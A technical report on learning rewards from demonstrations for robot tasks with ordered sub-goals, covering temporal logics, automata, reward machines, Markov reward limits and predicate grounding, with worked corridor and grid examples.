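# Learning rewards from demonstrations when a task has ordered sub-goals

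## Tasks with ordered sub-goals and the notation for them

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour pursues that reward. Roboticists care about it because showing a robot what to do is often easier than writing down a number for every situation it might meet. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. Drivers constantly and competently trade off speed, following distance and closeness to the kerb, but would struggle to state how much weight they give each one.

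Some tasks break into sub-goals, conditions that the robot must reach in a certain order to complete the task. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) uses a warehouse robot that must pick up a box at one place and then deliver it to another. Reaching the delivery point before picking up the box achieves nothing. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) singles out such tasks as particularly hard for a learner that has only demonstrations.

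A learner therefore needs a way to represent the order of the sub-goals. One option is a temporal logic formula, which is true of some executions and false of others. Another is a finite automaton, whose state records how far an execution has progressed. For the logics used here, one can usually convert the formula into an automaton, and much of the field switches between the two.

### Decision processes, demonstrations and rewards

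The usual model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state and action, or on the current transition, and not on how the agent got there.

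A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an execution is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces later rewards more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 on the third move adds 0.81 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions by someone carrying out the task. Puranic and colleagues consider recordings made on the robot itself, where a person either steers it remotely or guides its arm by hand. The recording contains no rewards. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell set out the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.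 The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed for that reason, and contrasts it with behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions state by state without inferring their purpose.

Abbeel and Ng used "apprenticeship learning" to mean learning from an expert in general. Puranic and colleagues use it more narrowly, as does this report, to mean learning both a reward and a policy from demonstrations.

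People do not always take the best action, so a model of the demonstrator has to leave room for slips. The most common one is the maximum-entropy demonstrator, who favours better actions but chooses among them with some randomness. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, write the demonstrator's objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(r_t + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

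where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the actions. A small $\lambda$ gives someone who nearly always picks the best action, a large one gives someone close to random.

A reward is misspecified if its best policy differs from what the demonstrator wanted. Such a reward may still fit every demonstration.

### Two running examples

The first example is invented and small enough to work through by hand. A corridor has three cells in a row, A, M and B, and a robot starts at M. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The task is "visit A, then B". The quickest solution takes three moves (left, right, right) and passes through the cells M, A, M, B.

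The second comes from *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017). A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid and senses the colour of the tile it is on. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot. The robot must reach a charger without touching lava, and if it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. A route that goes through water, over a drying tile and on to a charger succeeds, but the same route without the drying tile fails, even though it ends at the same charger.

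Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a task as a set of executions, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. They call this set the specification. An execution earns 1 if it belongs to the specification and 0 otherwise. A task formula is a compact way to write the specification, and is true of exactly those executions that count as doing the task.

### Writing the order as a formula

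Temporal logic starts from predicates, which are yes-or-no facts about a state, such as "the robot is on a charging tile". A labelling function lists the predicates that hold in each state. The corridor has two predicates, $A$ and $B$, each true only in the cell of the same name. Cell A therefore has the label $\{A\}$, cell B has $\{B\}$, and cell M has the empty label. The quickest execution gives the sequence of labels $\varnothing, \{A\}, \varnothing, \{B\}$. Formulas are evaluated on this sequence alone, so they cannot depend on anything the labels leave out.

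Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that some authors record the labels only when they change, while others record them at every time step. The choice affects "A at the next step" but not "eventually A". Demonstrations are usually recorded at regular steps, so it is natural to use one label per step.

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, combines predicates with the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "implies" ($\Rightarrow$), and with operators over time:

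- $X\varphi$ ("next") holds at a step if $\varphi$ holds at the following step.
- $\varphi\, U \psi$ ("until") holds if $\psi$ holds now or at some later step, and $\varphi$ holds at every step before that one.
- $F\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step. It is short for "true until $\varphi$".
- $G\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step. It is short for $\neg F \neg\varphi$.

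The original logic describes infinite sequences. Demonstrations and a robot's practice episodes are finite, so most work on rewards uses a version for finite sequences that goes back to De Giacomo and Vardi in 2013. The operators keep their meaning, except that "later" only covers steps up to the end of the sequence.

The corridor task becomes

$$F(A \wedge F B),$$

The formula $F(A \wedge FB)$ means that at some step the robot is at A, and at that step or later it is at B. We can check it against the execution M, A, M, B by working from the inside out. $B$ holds at the last step, so $FB$ holds at all four steps. $A$ holds only at the second step, so $A \wedge FB$ holds only there, which makes the whole formula true at the first step. In the execution M, B, M, A, $FB$ is false when the robot reaches A, so the whole formula is false.

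The formula allows the robot to visit B before A, provided it visits B again after A, so the execution M, B, M, A, M, B satisfies it. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of 22 patterns that draws on 245 mission requirements from robotics papers, lists this formula as "sequenced visit" and separates it from "ordered visit", which forbids going to the second place before the first. Adding the condition $\neg B\, U A$ ("no B until A") gives the stricter task. The English instruction "visit A, then B" can mean either task, and a demonstrator who walks straight to A and then to B satisfies both. The corridor task uses the looser reading.

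For the grid, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use operators that look backwards. $H\varphi$ ("historically") holds if $\varphi$ has held at every step so far, $P\varphi$ ("once") if it has held at least once, and $\varphi\, S \psi$ ("since") if $\varphi$ has held at every step after the last time $\psi$ did. Reaching a charger and avoiding lava is $H(\neg\text{red}) \wedge P(\text{yellow})$. The drying rule is

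$$H\big((\text{yellow} \wedge P\,\text{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\text{blue}\; S\; \text{brown})\big).$$

Whenever the robot is on a charger, it must have dried off since it was last in water, if it has ever been in water. A robot that dries off but gets wet again before charging breaks the rule, as intended.

The same rule can also be written with forward-looking operators, as $G(\text{blue} \Rightarrow (\neg\text{yellow}\; W\; \text{brown}))$. Here $W$ is a weak "until", which allows the second condition never to come true as long as the first keeps holding. With the ordinary "until", a robot that charged while dry and later went through a puddle would fail unless it then found a drying tile, even though the rule doesn't require it to dry off.

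### From the formula to a machine

To judge $F(A \wedge FB)$ step by step, a machine does not have to store the whole execution. It only has to know whether the robot has yet to reach A, has reached A and still needs B, or has finished. Those are the three nodes of the corridor automaton. ("Node" is the word Shehab and colleagues use for a state of the machine, to keep it apart from a state of the environment.) At each step the automaton takes in the label of the robot's new cell and moves along the matching transition:

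| Node | Robot arrives at A | Robot arrives at M | Robot arrives at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, waiting for A | go to $u_1$ | stay | stay |
| $u_1$, waiting for B | stay | stay | go to $u_2$ |
| $u_2$, done | stay | stay | stay |

The automaton accepts an execution if it finishes in $u_2$. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, draw a three-node machine for the formula $\neg A\, U (A \wedge FB)$. This formula is true of exactly the same executions, even though it looks stricter. If B comes after any visit to A, it also comes after the first.

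This translation always works for finite sequences. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026), crediting De Giacomo and Vardi, states that every formula has a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. For infinite sequences, Tumova and colleagues say that the size of the automaton in general grows exponentially with the length of the formula, though in practice the automaton is usually much smaller.

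If the episode ends at the first charge, the grid automaton is hardly larger than the corridor's. It needs four nodes: dry, wet, done and failed. Water moves the automaton from dry to wet, and a drying tile moves it back. Lava moves it from dry or wet to failed. A charger moves it from dry to done and from wet to failed.

A reward machine adds numerical rewards to an automaton, which only accepts or rejects. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) define one as a finite set of nodes with an initial node, a set of terminal nodes, a rule $\delta_u$ for moving between nodes when labels come in, and a rule $\delta_r$ for the reward. In the general version, each node outputs a reward function over environment transitions. In what they call a simple reward machine, each transition outputs a number. This is enough for the corridor, where the move from $u_1$ to $u_2$ gives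 a reward of 1 and every other transition gives 0.

A machine can attach the reward to a node or to a transition. Adalat and Belardinelli describe the common construction, in which the accepting node outputs 1. If the episode continues after the task is complete, this machine gives a reward at every step, whereas a machine that rewards the transition into $u_2$ does so only once. If the robot stops when it completes the task, the placement makes no difference.

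### The product process

The reward machine's payment is not a Markov reward over the cells of the corridor, since moving right from M to B pays 1 if the robot has already been to A and nothing if it has not. The remedy is to run the environment and the automaton together and count the pair (cell, node) as the state. The result is the product process. Three cells and three nodes give nine combined states:

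| Combined state | After "left" | After "right" |
|---|---|---|
| (A, $u_0$) | (A, $u_1$) | (M, $u_0$) |
| (M, $u_0$), the start | (A, $u_1$) | (B, $u_0$) |
| (B, $u_0$) | (M, $u_0$) | (B, $u_0$) |
| (A, $u_1$) | (A, $u_1$) | (M, $u_1$) |
| (M, $u_1$) | (A, $u_1$) | (B, $u_2$), reward 1 |
| (B, $u_1$) | (M, $u_1$) | (B, $u_2$), reward 1 |
| (A, $u_2$) | (A, $u_2$) | (M, $u_2$) |
| (M, $u_2$) | (A, $u_2$) | (B, $u_2$) |
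| (B, $u_2$) | (M, $u_2$) | (B, $u_2$) |

In every row the reward depends only on the combined state and the action. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the general point that even if the rewards are non-Markovian relative to the environment's states, they are Markovian relative to pairs of environment state and machine node. All the standard methods for Markov decision processes therefore apply to the pairs.

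Two of the nine states never occur. The robot cannot be at A while A is still the next sub-goal, because reaching A advances the machine, and the same holds for B. If the episode stops on completion, (A, $u_2$) and (M, $u_2$) never occur either, which leaves five states. Shehab and colleagues define the demonstrator's policy only on the accessible pairs. This matters when inferring a machine from behaviour, because demonstrations cannot show what the demonstrator would do in a state that never occurs.

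With $\gamma = 0.9$, working backwards from the end of the task gives a best return of 1 from (M, $u_1$), where one move finishes the task, 0.9 from (A, $u_1$), 0.81 from the start (M, $u_0$) and about 0.73 from (B, $u_0$). A robot that begins by going right still completes the task, but in five moves instead of three, for a return of about 0.66. The discount factor therefore favors finishing sooner, though the formula can be satisfied at any speed. The best action at M is left when the machine is in $u_0$ and A is the next sub-goal, and right when it is in $u_1$ and B is next.

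### Signals, time bounds and robustness

LTL describes facts that are either true or false at successive steps. A robot arm or a drone instead produces measurements, such as positions, distances and speeds, and its task may have deadlines. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Tumova and colleagues credit to Maler and Nickovic in 2004, is designed for such measurements and deadlines. Its predicates are inequalities on a real-valued signal. A function $\mu$ takes the measurement $x(t)$ at time $t$, and the predicate holds when $\mu(x(t)) \ge 0$. For example, "the distance $d$ to the charger is below 0.5" corresponds to $\mu = 0.5 - d$.

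The temporal operators are those of LTL, each with a time interval $I$ measured from the present. $F_I\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds at least once within $I$. $G_I\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds throughout $I$. $\varphi\, U_I \psi$ holds if $\psi$ comes true at some moment within $I$ and $\varphi$ holds up to that moment. An operator written without an interval has no deadline.

Besides a verdict, STL gives a score, the robustness of an execution. Tumova and colleagues trace it to Donzé and Maler in 2010. The rules follow the shape of the formula:

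- the score of a predicate is the value of $\mu$;
- "not" flips the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of the two scores;
- $F_I$ takes the largest score in the interval;
- $G_I$ takes the smallest score in the interval.

Each moment in $I$ is assigned the smaller of $\psi$'s score at that moment and $\varphi$'s lowest score up to then. The score of $\varphi\, U_I \psi$ is the largest of these values.

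Two examples with invented numbers show how the scores are calculated. Suppose a robot's distance $d$ to a charger is 3, 1 and 0.2 at times 0, 1 and 2. For "eventually the distance is below 0.5", the values of $0.5 - d$ are −2.5, −0.5 and 0.3, and the score is the largest, 0.3. With a deadline at time 1, the last reading no longer counts and the score falls to −0.5. Now suppose the robot's clearance from the nearest obstacle is 0.4, 0.15 and 0.3. For "always the clearance is above 0.1", subtracting 0.1 gives 0.3, 0.05 and 0.2, and the score is the smallest, 0.05. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) applies the same rule to "always $x > 3$", whose score is the minimum of $x - 3$ over the samples.

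Nesting handles order. Put the corridor on a line, with A at −1, M at 0 and B at 1, and let "at A" mean within 0.25 of −1 and "at B" within 0.25 of 1. A robot passes through the positions 0, −0.9, 0 and 0.8:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score of "at A" | −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.75 | −1.55 |
| Score of "at B" | −0.75 | −1.65 | −0.75 | 0.05 |
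| Score of "eventually at B" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Smaller of "at A" and "eventually at B" | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.75 | −1.55 |

The score of $F(A \wedge FB)$ is the largest entry in the bottom row, 0.05, so the robot completed the task but barely entered B's zone. If the two visits are swapped, so that the positions are 0, 0.8, 0, −0.9, the score is −0.75.

A positive score means that the execution satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that it violates it. Definitions differ on a score of zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while Tumova and colleagues count a predicate with $\mu = 0$ as true. *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) defines a robustness degree as how much the signal can be disturbed before the verdict flips, and the size of the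 score computed from largest and smallest values never exceeds that amount. In the clearance example, every reading could therefore be off by any amount less than 0.05 and the robot would still have kept its distance.

The score depends only on a single critical reading, so a robot that kept a clearance of 0.15 the whole way gets the same 0.05 as one that came that close only once. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", the score is the smaller of their two numbers, even if the units differ. Half a metre of clearance can therefore count for less than one metre per second of spare speed. Puranic and colleagues deal with the units by assuming known bounds on each score and rescaling all of them to a common range, but someone still has to choose the bounds.

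## Deciding whether the reward needs memory, and in what form

A Markov reward is the simplest kind to learn, and standard training methods work on it directly, so it makes sense to check first whether one is enough. It isn't enough in the corridor, because the quickest solution passes through M twice, and the correct action there is left the first time and right the second.

### The corridor under a Markov reward

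With a Markov reward and a discount factor below 1, the best return from a cell, and the actions that achieve it, don't depend on how the robot got there. Suppose "left, then right" is optimal under such a reward. The robot goes left at M on its first move and right at M on its third, so both must be best actions there. A robot that always goes left at M, and so moves back and forth between A and M forever, therefore does just as well as one that completes the task.

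*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves the general version. Under a Markov reward, each state has a set of best actions, and the optimal policies are exactly those that choose only from these sets. Any mixture of two optimal policies is therefore optimal.

Allowing for randomness in the demonstrator doesn't help. A maximum-entropy demonstrator with a Markov reward goes left at M with the same probability $p$ on every visit. The chance of going left and then right is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, when $p = 1/2$. So even with unlimited perfect demonstrations, the best-fitting Markov reward implies a demonstrator who goes left at M only half the time on each visit.

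The one exception is when every episode lasts exactly three moves. The best action can then depend on how many moves remain, so the number of remaining moves serves as a memory. For example, suppose we give a reward of 2 for moving from A to M, 1 for moving from M to B, and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, "left, right, right" earns 2.61 and the next best plan earns 1.81. This doesn't work with four moves. Let $x$ be the discounted value of a round trip from M to A and back, and $y$ the value of a round trip from M to B and back. Going to A and then to B earns $x + \gamma^2 y$. This exceeds the $x + \gamma^2 x$ from two trips to A only if $y > x$, and the $y + \gamma^2 y$ from two trips to B only if $x > y$. No Markov reward can satisfy both conditions.

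*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory. It defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of executions, and proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, because any reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal also makes zigzags optimal. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward.

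They also found a linear program that decides in polynomial time whether a task has a Markov reward in a given environment, and returns one if it exists. But the program needs the complete task as input, which someone with only a handful of demonstrations doesn't have.

Whether a reward needs memory also depends on what the state records. If a warehouse robot's state includes whether it is holding the box, a Markov reward for delivering the box is enough. In the corridor, adding one bit to the state for "has been to A" would be enough. Recording the whole history would also work, but the number of possible histories grows quickly with each move, a problem Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call the curse of history. Twenty moves in the corridor allow about a million action sequences, while the automaton needs three nodes.

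If demonstrators act differently in the same recorded state depending on what they did earlier, the state may be missing something. This evidence is weak, because the difference may be a slip or the two actions may be equally good. Seeing no such difference is also weak evidence that the state is complete, because a demonstrator who never steps in water provides no information about the need to dry off.

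### The learned reward that led into the lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested a Markov reward on a simplified version of their grid. They removed the water and drying tiles, so the task was only to reach a charger without touching lava. They learned the reward with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method that fits a reward to demonstrations, assuming a maximum-entropy demonstrator. They gave it their five demonstrations and three yes-or-no features: lava, charger and "is wet". With a discount factor of 0.69, the best route under the learned reward avoided the lava and reached a charger.

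They then removed the top left charging tile without changing the reward or the discount factor. A safe route to a charger still existed, but the best route under the learned reward now went through lava.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose reaching a charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each lava tile gives a reward of −0.4. One charger is five safe moves away. A second charger is four moves away by a route that crosses lava on the third move, or ten moves away by a safe detour.

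| Route | Return with $\gamma = 0.69$ | Return with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| First charger, safe | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Second charger, through lava | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Second charger, safe detour | 0.04 | 0.63 |

With a discount factor of 0.69, the robot goes safely to the first charger when it is there, but walks through lava when that charger is removed. Any lava penalty between about 0.21 and 0.62 produces the same two behaviours. The robot's best route on the original map is the same whether the penalty is 0.4 or 0.7, but only 0.7 is safe on the altered map. A discount factor of 0.95 would also have kept the robot out of the lava. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discount factors can fix their example, but object that someone would have to tune them, which defeats the aim of learning the task automatically.

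The demonstration shows that a reward can produce the right behaviour on the map where it was learned and fail after a small change to the map. It is not evidence that the task needed memory, because without the water there is no order to remember, and in the invented example a lava penalty of 0.7 works on both maps. The demonstration also covers only one grid, one set of features and one discount factor, so we can't use it to estimate how often such failures happen.

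The comparison with formulas is also a little uneven. The formula for "recharge and avoid lava", $H(\neg\text{red}) \wedge P(\text{yellow})$, gives 0 to every route through lava on any map. But Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote that formula into the robot by hand and inferred only the drying rule, whereas the Markov reward for lava had to be learned from demonstrations. The formula also gives the robot no reason to stay out of lava if the only way to a charger leads through it, because every route then earns 0.

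Still, changed surroundings are a general concern. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, warn that inverse reinforcement learning may overfit to its training environment, so a reward learned in one kitchen may fail in another. Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each environment but no single one that works in all of them.

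### Forms that can represent the order

Once a Markov reward over the recorded states is ruled out, there are five main candidates.

| Form | What it can express | Who can read it | What it costs to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of Markov rewards | Stages in one fixed order, with degrees of success within each | Whoever can interpret each stage's reward | Splitting the demonstrations into stages, then learning a reward for each |
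| LTL formula | Order, alternatives and prohibitions, as pass or fail | People trained in temporal logic, with mistakes | A search over formulas, hard in the worst case |
| STL formula | The same, plus deadlines and a robustness score | The same people, if they also know the units | The same search, plus thresholds and time bounds |
| Automaton | Pass or fail, including some counting rules that LTL lacks | Most people, while the diagram is small | A search over machines, hard in the worst case |
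| Reward machine | What an automaton can, plus degrees of success | As for an automaton, though the numbers are harder to judge | The machine and its rewards |

Chou and colleagues object that a sequence of rewards covers only tasks with a single fixed order, while a temporal logic formula can allow several. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) loosen that restriction in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* by learning several Markov rewards and a small recurrent network that estimates from the history which one is active at each step. On a grid, a mouse labyrinth and a large set of robot manipulation recordings, their model predicted held-out demonstrations better than the alternatives they compared, though predicting a demonstrator well is different from completing the task. People could name the stages it found, but the rule for switching between them is spread over the network's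 weights, so nobody can check it as they could check the formula $F(A \wedge FB)$.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective by the policy rankings each can produce. Reward machines can produce every ranking that Markov rewards can, since a Markov reward is a reward machine with one node. But LTL and reward machines can each produce rankings that the other can't. In a deterministic environment, every deterministic policy either satisfies an LTL formula or doesn't, so LTL can't put three such policies in strict order.

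LTL has its own advantage when executions never end. Under the rule "never touch lava", a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of touching lava at every step scores 0, because it will touch lava eventually, while a policy that never touches it scores 1. A discounted reward changes gradually with the policy and can't reproduce that jump. This hardly matters for demonstrations, because they are finite. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward machines cover both LTL and regular expressions over finite sequences. They can therefore handle a rule like "visit the charger an even number of times", which no LTL formula over that predicate can express, with only two nodes.

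When time runs in discrete steps, Subramani and colleagues treat STL as equivalent to LTL, since "next" can express a deadline of two steps. STL's main addition is then the robustness score. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) notes that methods based on robustness need a numerical function for every predicate. Such a function is easy to write for "within half a metre of the charger" but much harder for "the table is clean".

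#### "As fast as possible"

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues admit that a pass-or-fail reward can't express "run as fast as possible", but they reply that one can often restate such a goal. In their example, a runner in a race has some chance of entering a losing state at every step, so a runner who only cares about winning will hurry.

The reply holds where that risk exists. If the chance of losing is 2% per step whatever the runner does, a runner who needs 10 steps wins with probability 0.82 and one who needs 20 steps wins with probability 0.67. The 0.98 chance of surviving each step acts as a discount factor. The corridor has no such risk, so the three-move and five-move solutions both earn exactly 1. If running faster also makes a fall more likely, a runner who maximises the chance of winning may slow down. A reward machine with discounting can encode the preference for speed directly.

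#### Reading and learning the forms

Studies of actual readers cast doubt on an argument often made for temporal logic, that people can read a formula and check it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions by asking people to translate LTL into English, translate English into LTL, and judge whether given executions satisfied a formula. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), which also tested people with no training in formal methods, concluded that temporal logic specifications are not inherently interpretable, and that experts overestimate how interpretable they are. Reward machines look more procedural, with one node per stage, and *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) found the machines in its experiments easy to interpret and modify. That is the judgement of specialists, though, which the STL study gives some reason to distrust.

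Learning a formula or automaton from examples is also hard in theory. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) shows that it is NP-hard to find an LTL formula of limited size that is true of every good execution and false of every bad one, so no known algorithm solves all cases in polynomial time. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) recounts that Gold proved the search for the smallest automaton NP-hard in 1978. In 1993 Pitt and Warmuth showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within any polynomial factor of the smallest size. These are worst-case results, and a task with three or four nodes leaves far less to search.

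A more immediate problem is that those results assume both good and bad examples, while demonstrations are normally all good. The formula "true" is very short and fits them all. Chou and colleagues point out that asking for bad demonstrations can be unsafe, since it might mean spilling the drink or crashing into an obstacle. They instead assume that the demonstrator is trying to complete the task efficiently.

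### What the practitioner has to start with

The easiest case is when someone can write down the formula but doesn't know the reward values. For example, a warehouse manager knows that pickup comes before delivery. Tumova and colleagues describe tools that produce the formula from structured English or a graphical interface, and a growing body of work that uses language models to translate ordinary sentences into formulas. Demonstrations are then needed only for what the formula leaves open, such as how much extra time a wider clearance is worth.

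A robot that has the formula may still be unable to evaluate it. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) gave their agent formulas such as "reach the egg, the pickaxe and the door in that order, and avoid lava", but only images as observations. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing a task and −1 for making it impossible, and had to learn from these rewards which images showed which object. After practising on many formulas, it did almost as well as an agent given the true labels.

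Practitioners often have the predicates but not the formula. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues were in this position with the drying rule, since their robot could already sense tile colours. The number of possible tasks grows quickly. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* counts $M^K$ sequences of $K$ sub-goals drawn from $M$ predicates, so four colours and three sub-goals give 64 tasks before adding prohibitions or alternatives.

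If the learner is not told what counts as a sub-goal or how the sub-goals fit together, it has to infer both. Chou and colleagues learned the formula and the regions where its predicates hold, but gave the learner the number of predicates. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers both the labelling function and the reward machine.

### Where predicates come from

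Wherever the predicates come from, they must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward, a condition that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) states explicitly. If the corridor's only predicate were "at an end", the executions M, A, M, B and M, B, M, A would have identical labels, and no learner could tell which one succeeded, even with unlimited demonstrations.

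Most researchers write the labelling function by hand, using the simulator's internal state as its input. Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labelled recordings. It works from images, but someone must supply the labels. Since 2025, several groups have used language models and vision-language models for part of the work.

Creus Castanver and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the whole reward machine from a task description and a picture, including Python code for the labelling functions. One model drafted the machine, another criticised it, and a person could correct the result. Agents trained on these machines solved three long grid tasks on which no comparison method made progress. The approach does not use demonstrations, so any ambiguity in the description remains, such as the two readings of "Visit A, then B".

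Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, started from demonstrations. They showed a vision-language model a few image sequences of a person performing named skills, such as grasping and wiping, and asked it to propose predicates, which usually produced more than 100. A search then kept a small set that made planning efficient, including predicates such as "no objects on top of the table". The method failed completely without this selection step. Given only 6 demonstrations of one household task and 10 of another, the full system produced a correct plan in 25 of 30 trials in real buildings, compared with 16 for a vision-language model that planned directly. The system learned a model for planning rather than a reward, but its predicates are the kind a task formula needs.

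In all five failed trials, the learned task model was correct, but the vision-language model had misjudged whether some predicate held. Athalye and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced with much stronger models, so the error rate is out of date. This type of error still matters, because a single false label can move an automaton to the wrong node for the rest of an episode.

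*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) is designed to handle such errors. A language model writes the predicates and the reward machine, and a vision-language model labels the images. The system then keeps a probability for each node instead of committing to one. Suppose the corridor robot has a 25% chance of being at A, and its detector fires 90% of the time at A and 5% of the time elsewhere. When the detector fires, the system assigns a probability of 0.86 to having reached A and 0.14 to still waiting to reach it. The reward for a step is the change in the expected total, so an uncertain label earns only part of the reward.

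Vision-language models that score a whole image sequence tend to give later images higher scores just for being later. This method avoids that bias because the model judges each image by itself and the machine keeps track of the order. In grid navigation, robot manipulation and 3D object collection, agents trained this way succeeded more often than those trained with other rewards based on vision-language models. The method still needs some human work, because Parac and colleagues estimate each detector's error rates by comparing its output with true labels on a set of recordings.

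## Collecting demonstrations, and what a few of them leave undecided

Even with the right predicates and correct labels, successful demonstrations don't determine the task. Suppose someone in the corridor goes from M to A and then to B. That execution satisfies "visit A, then B", but also "visit A", "be at A after one move" and the empty task "true", which every execution satisfies. Demonstrations don't determine the reward either. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) note in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that a reward of zero everywhere makes every demonstration optimal.

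Suppose, for illustration, that every episode lasts three moves, so the corridor has eight possible executions. A task is a set of executions, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible tasks, and 128 of them contain "left, right, right". Labeling each further execution as a success or a failure halves that number. But "left, right, right" is the only three-move execution that visits A and then B, so a demonstrator who always succeeds can only repeat it, and all 128 tasks remain.

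Longer episodes allow several ways to succeed, so a new success can show that a guess was too strict, but never that it was too loose. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, credit Gold (1967) with the general result that no method is certain to settle on the right automaton or LTL formula from successes alone, however many it gets.

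### What can break the tie

Choosing the shortest formula that accepts every demonstration gives "true", which accepts every possible execution, while choosing the strictest gives a list of the demonstrated executions and counts everything else as failure. Roy and colleagues combine the two preferences, as Avellaneda and Petrenko had done for automata in 2018. They limit the formula's size and look for one that accepts every demonstration, where no stricter formula within the limit does the same.

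This can still go wrong in the corridor. The formulas $F(A \wedge FB)$ and $X(A \wedge FB)$ both have size 5, measured by the number of distinct sub-formulas. The second means "be at A after one move, and at B then or later". The demonstration M, A, M, B satisfies both, but the formula with $X$ is stricter, so the method rejects the correct one, $F(A \wedge FB)$. A second demonstration that starts from cell B reaches A one move later, which rules out the formula with $X$.

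Roy and colleagues tested their method on 12 common formulas, with 10,000 successful sequences for each. The better of their two algorithms returned a formula at least as strict as the true one in 5 cases. In the other 7, its formula allowed at least one execution that the true formula forbids. Some of those errors may come from the time limit and a shortcut in the search rather than from what the data left undecided. In another test, on recordings of a simulated drone, they learned that a change in yaw always comes with a change in roll. This may reflect how the drone flies rather than what its task requires, but a method that prefers strict formulas turns such regularities into rules.

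Failed examples can eliminate formulas that are too loose, but in general they still don't single out one formula. Ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) proved in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* that for most fragments of LTL over finite executions, no finite set of successes and failures can single out one formula. For instance, "eventually A" and "A within $n$ steps" agree on every example if $n$ is larger than the length of the longest one.

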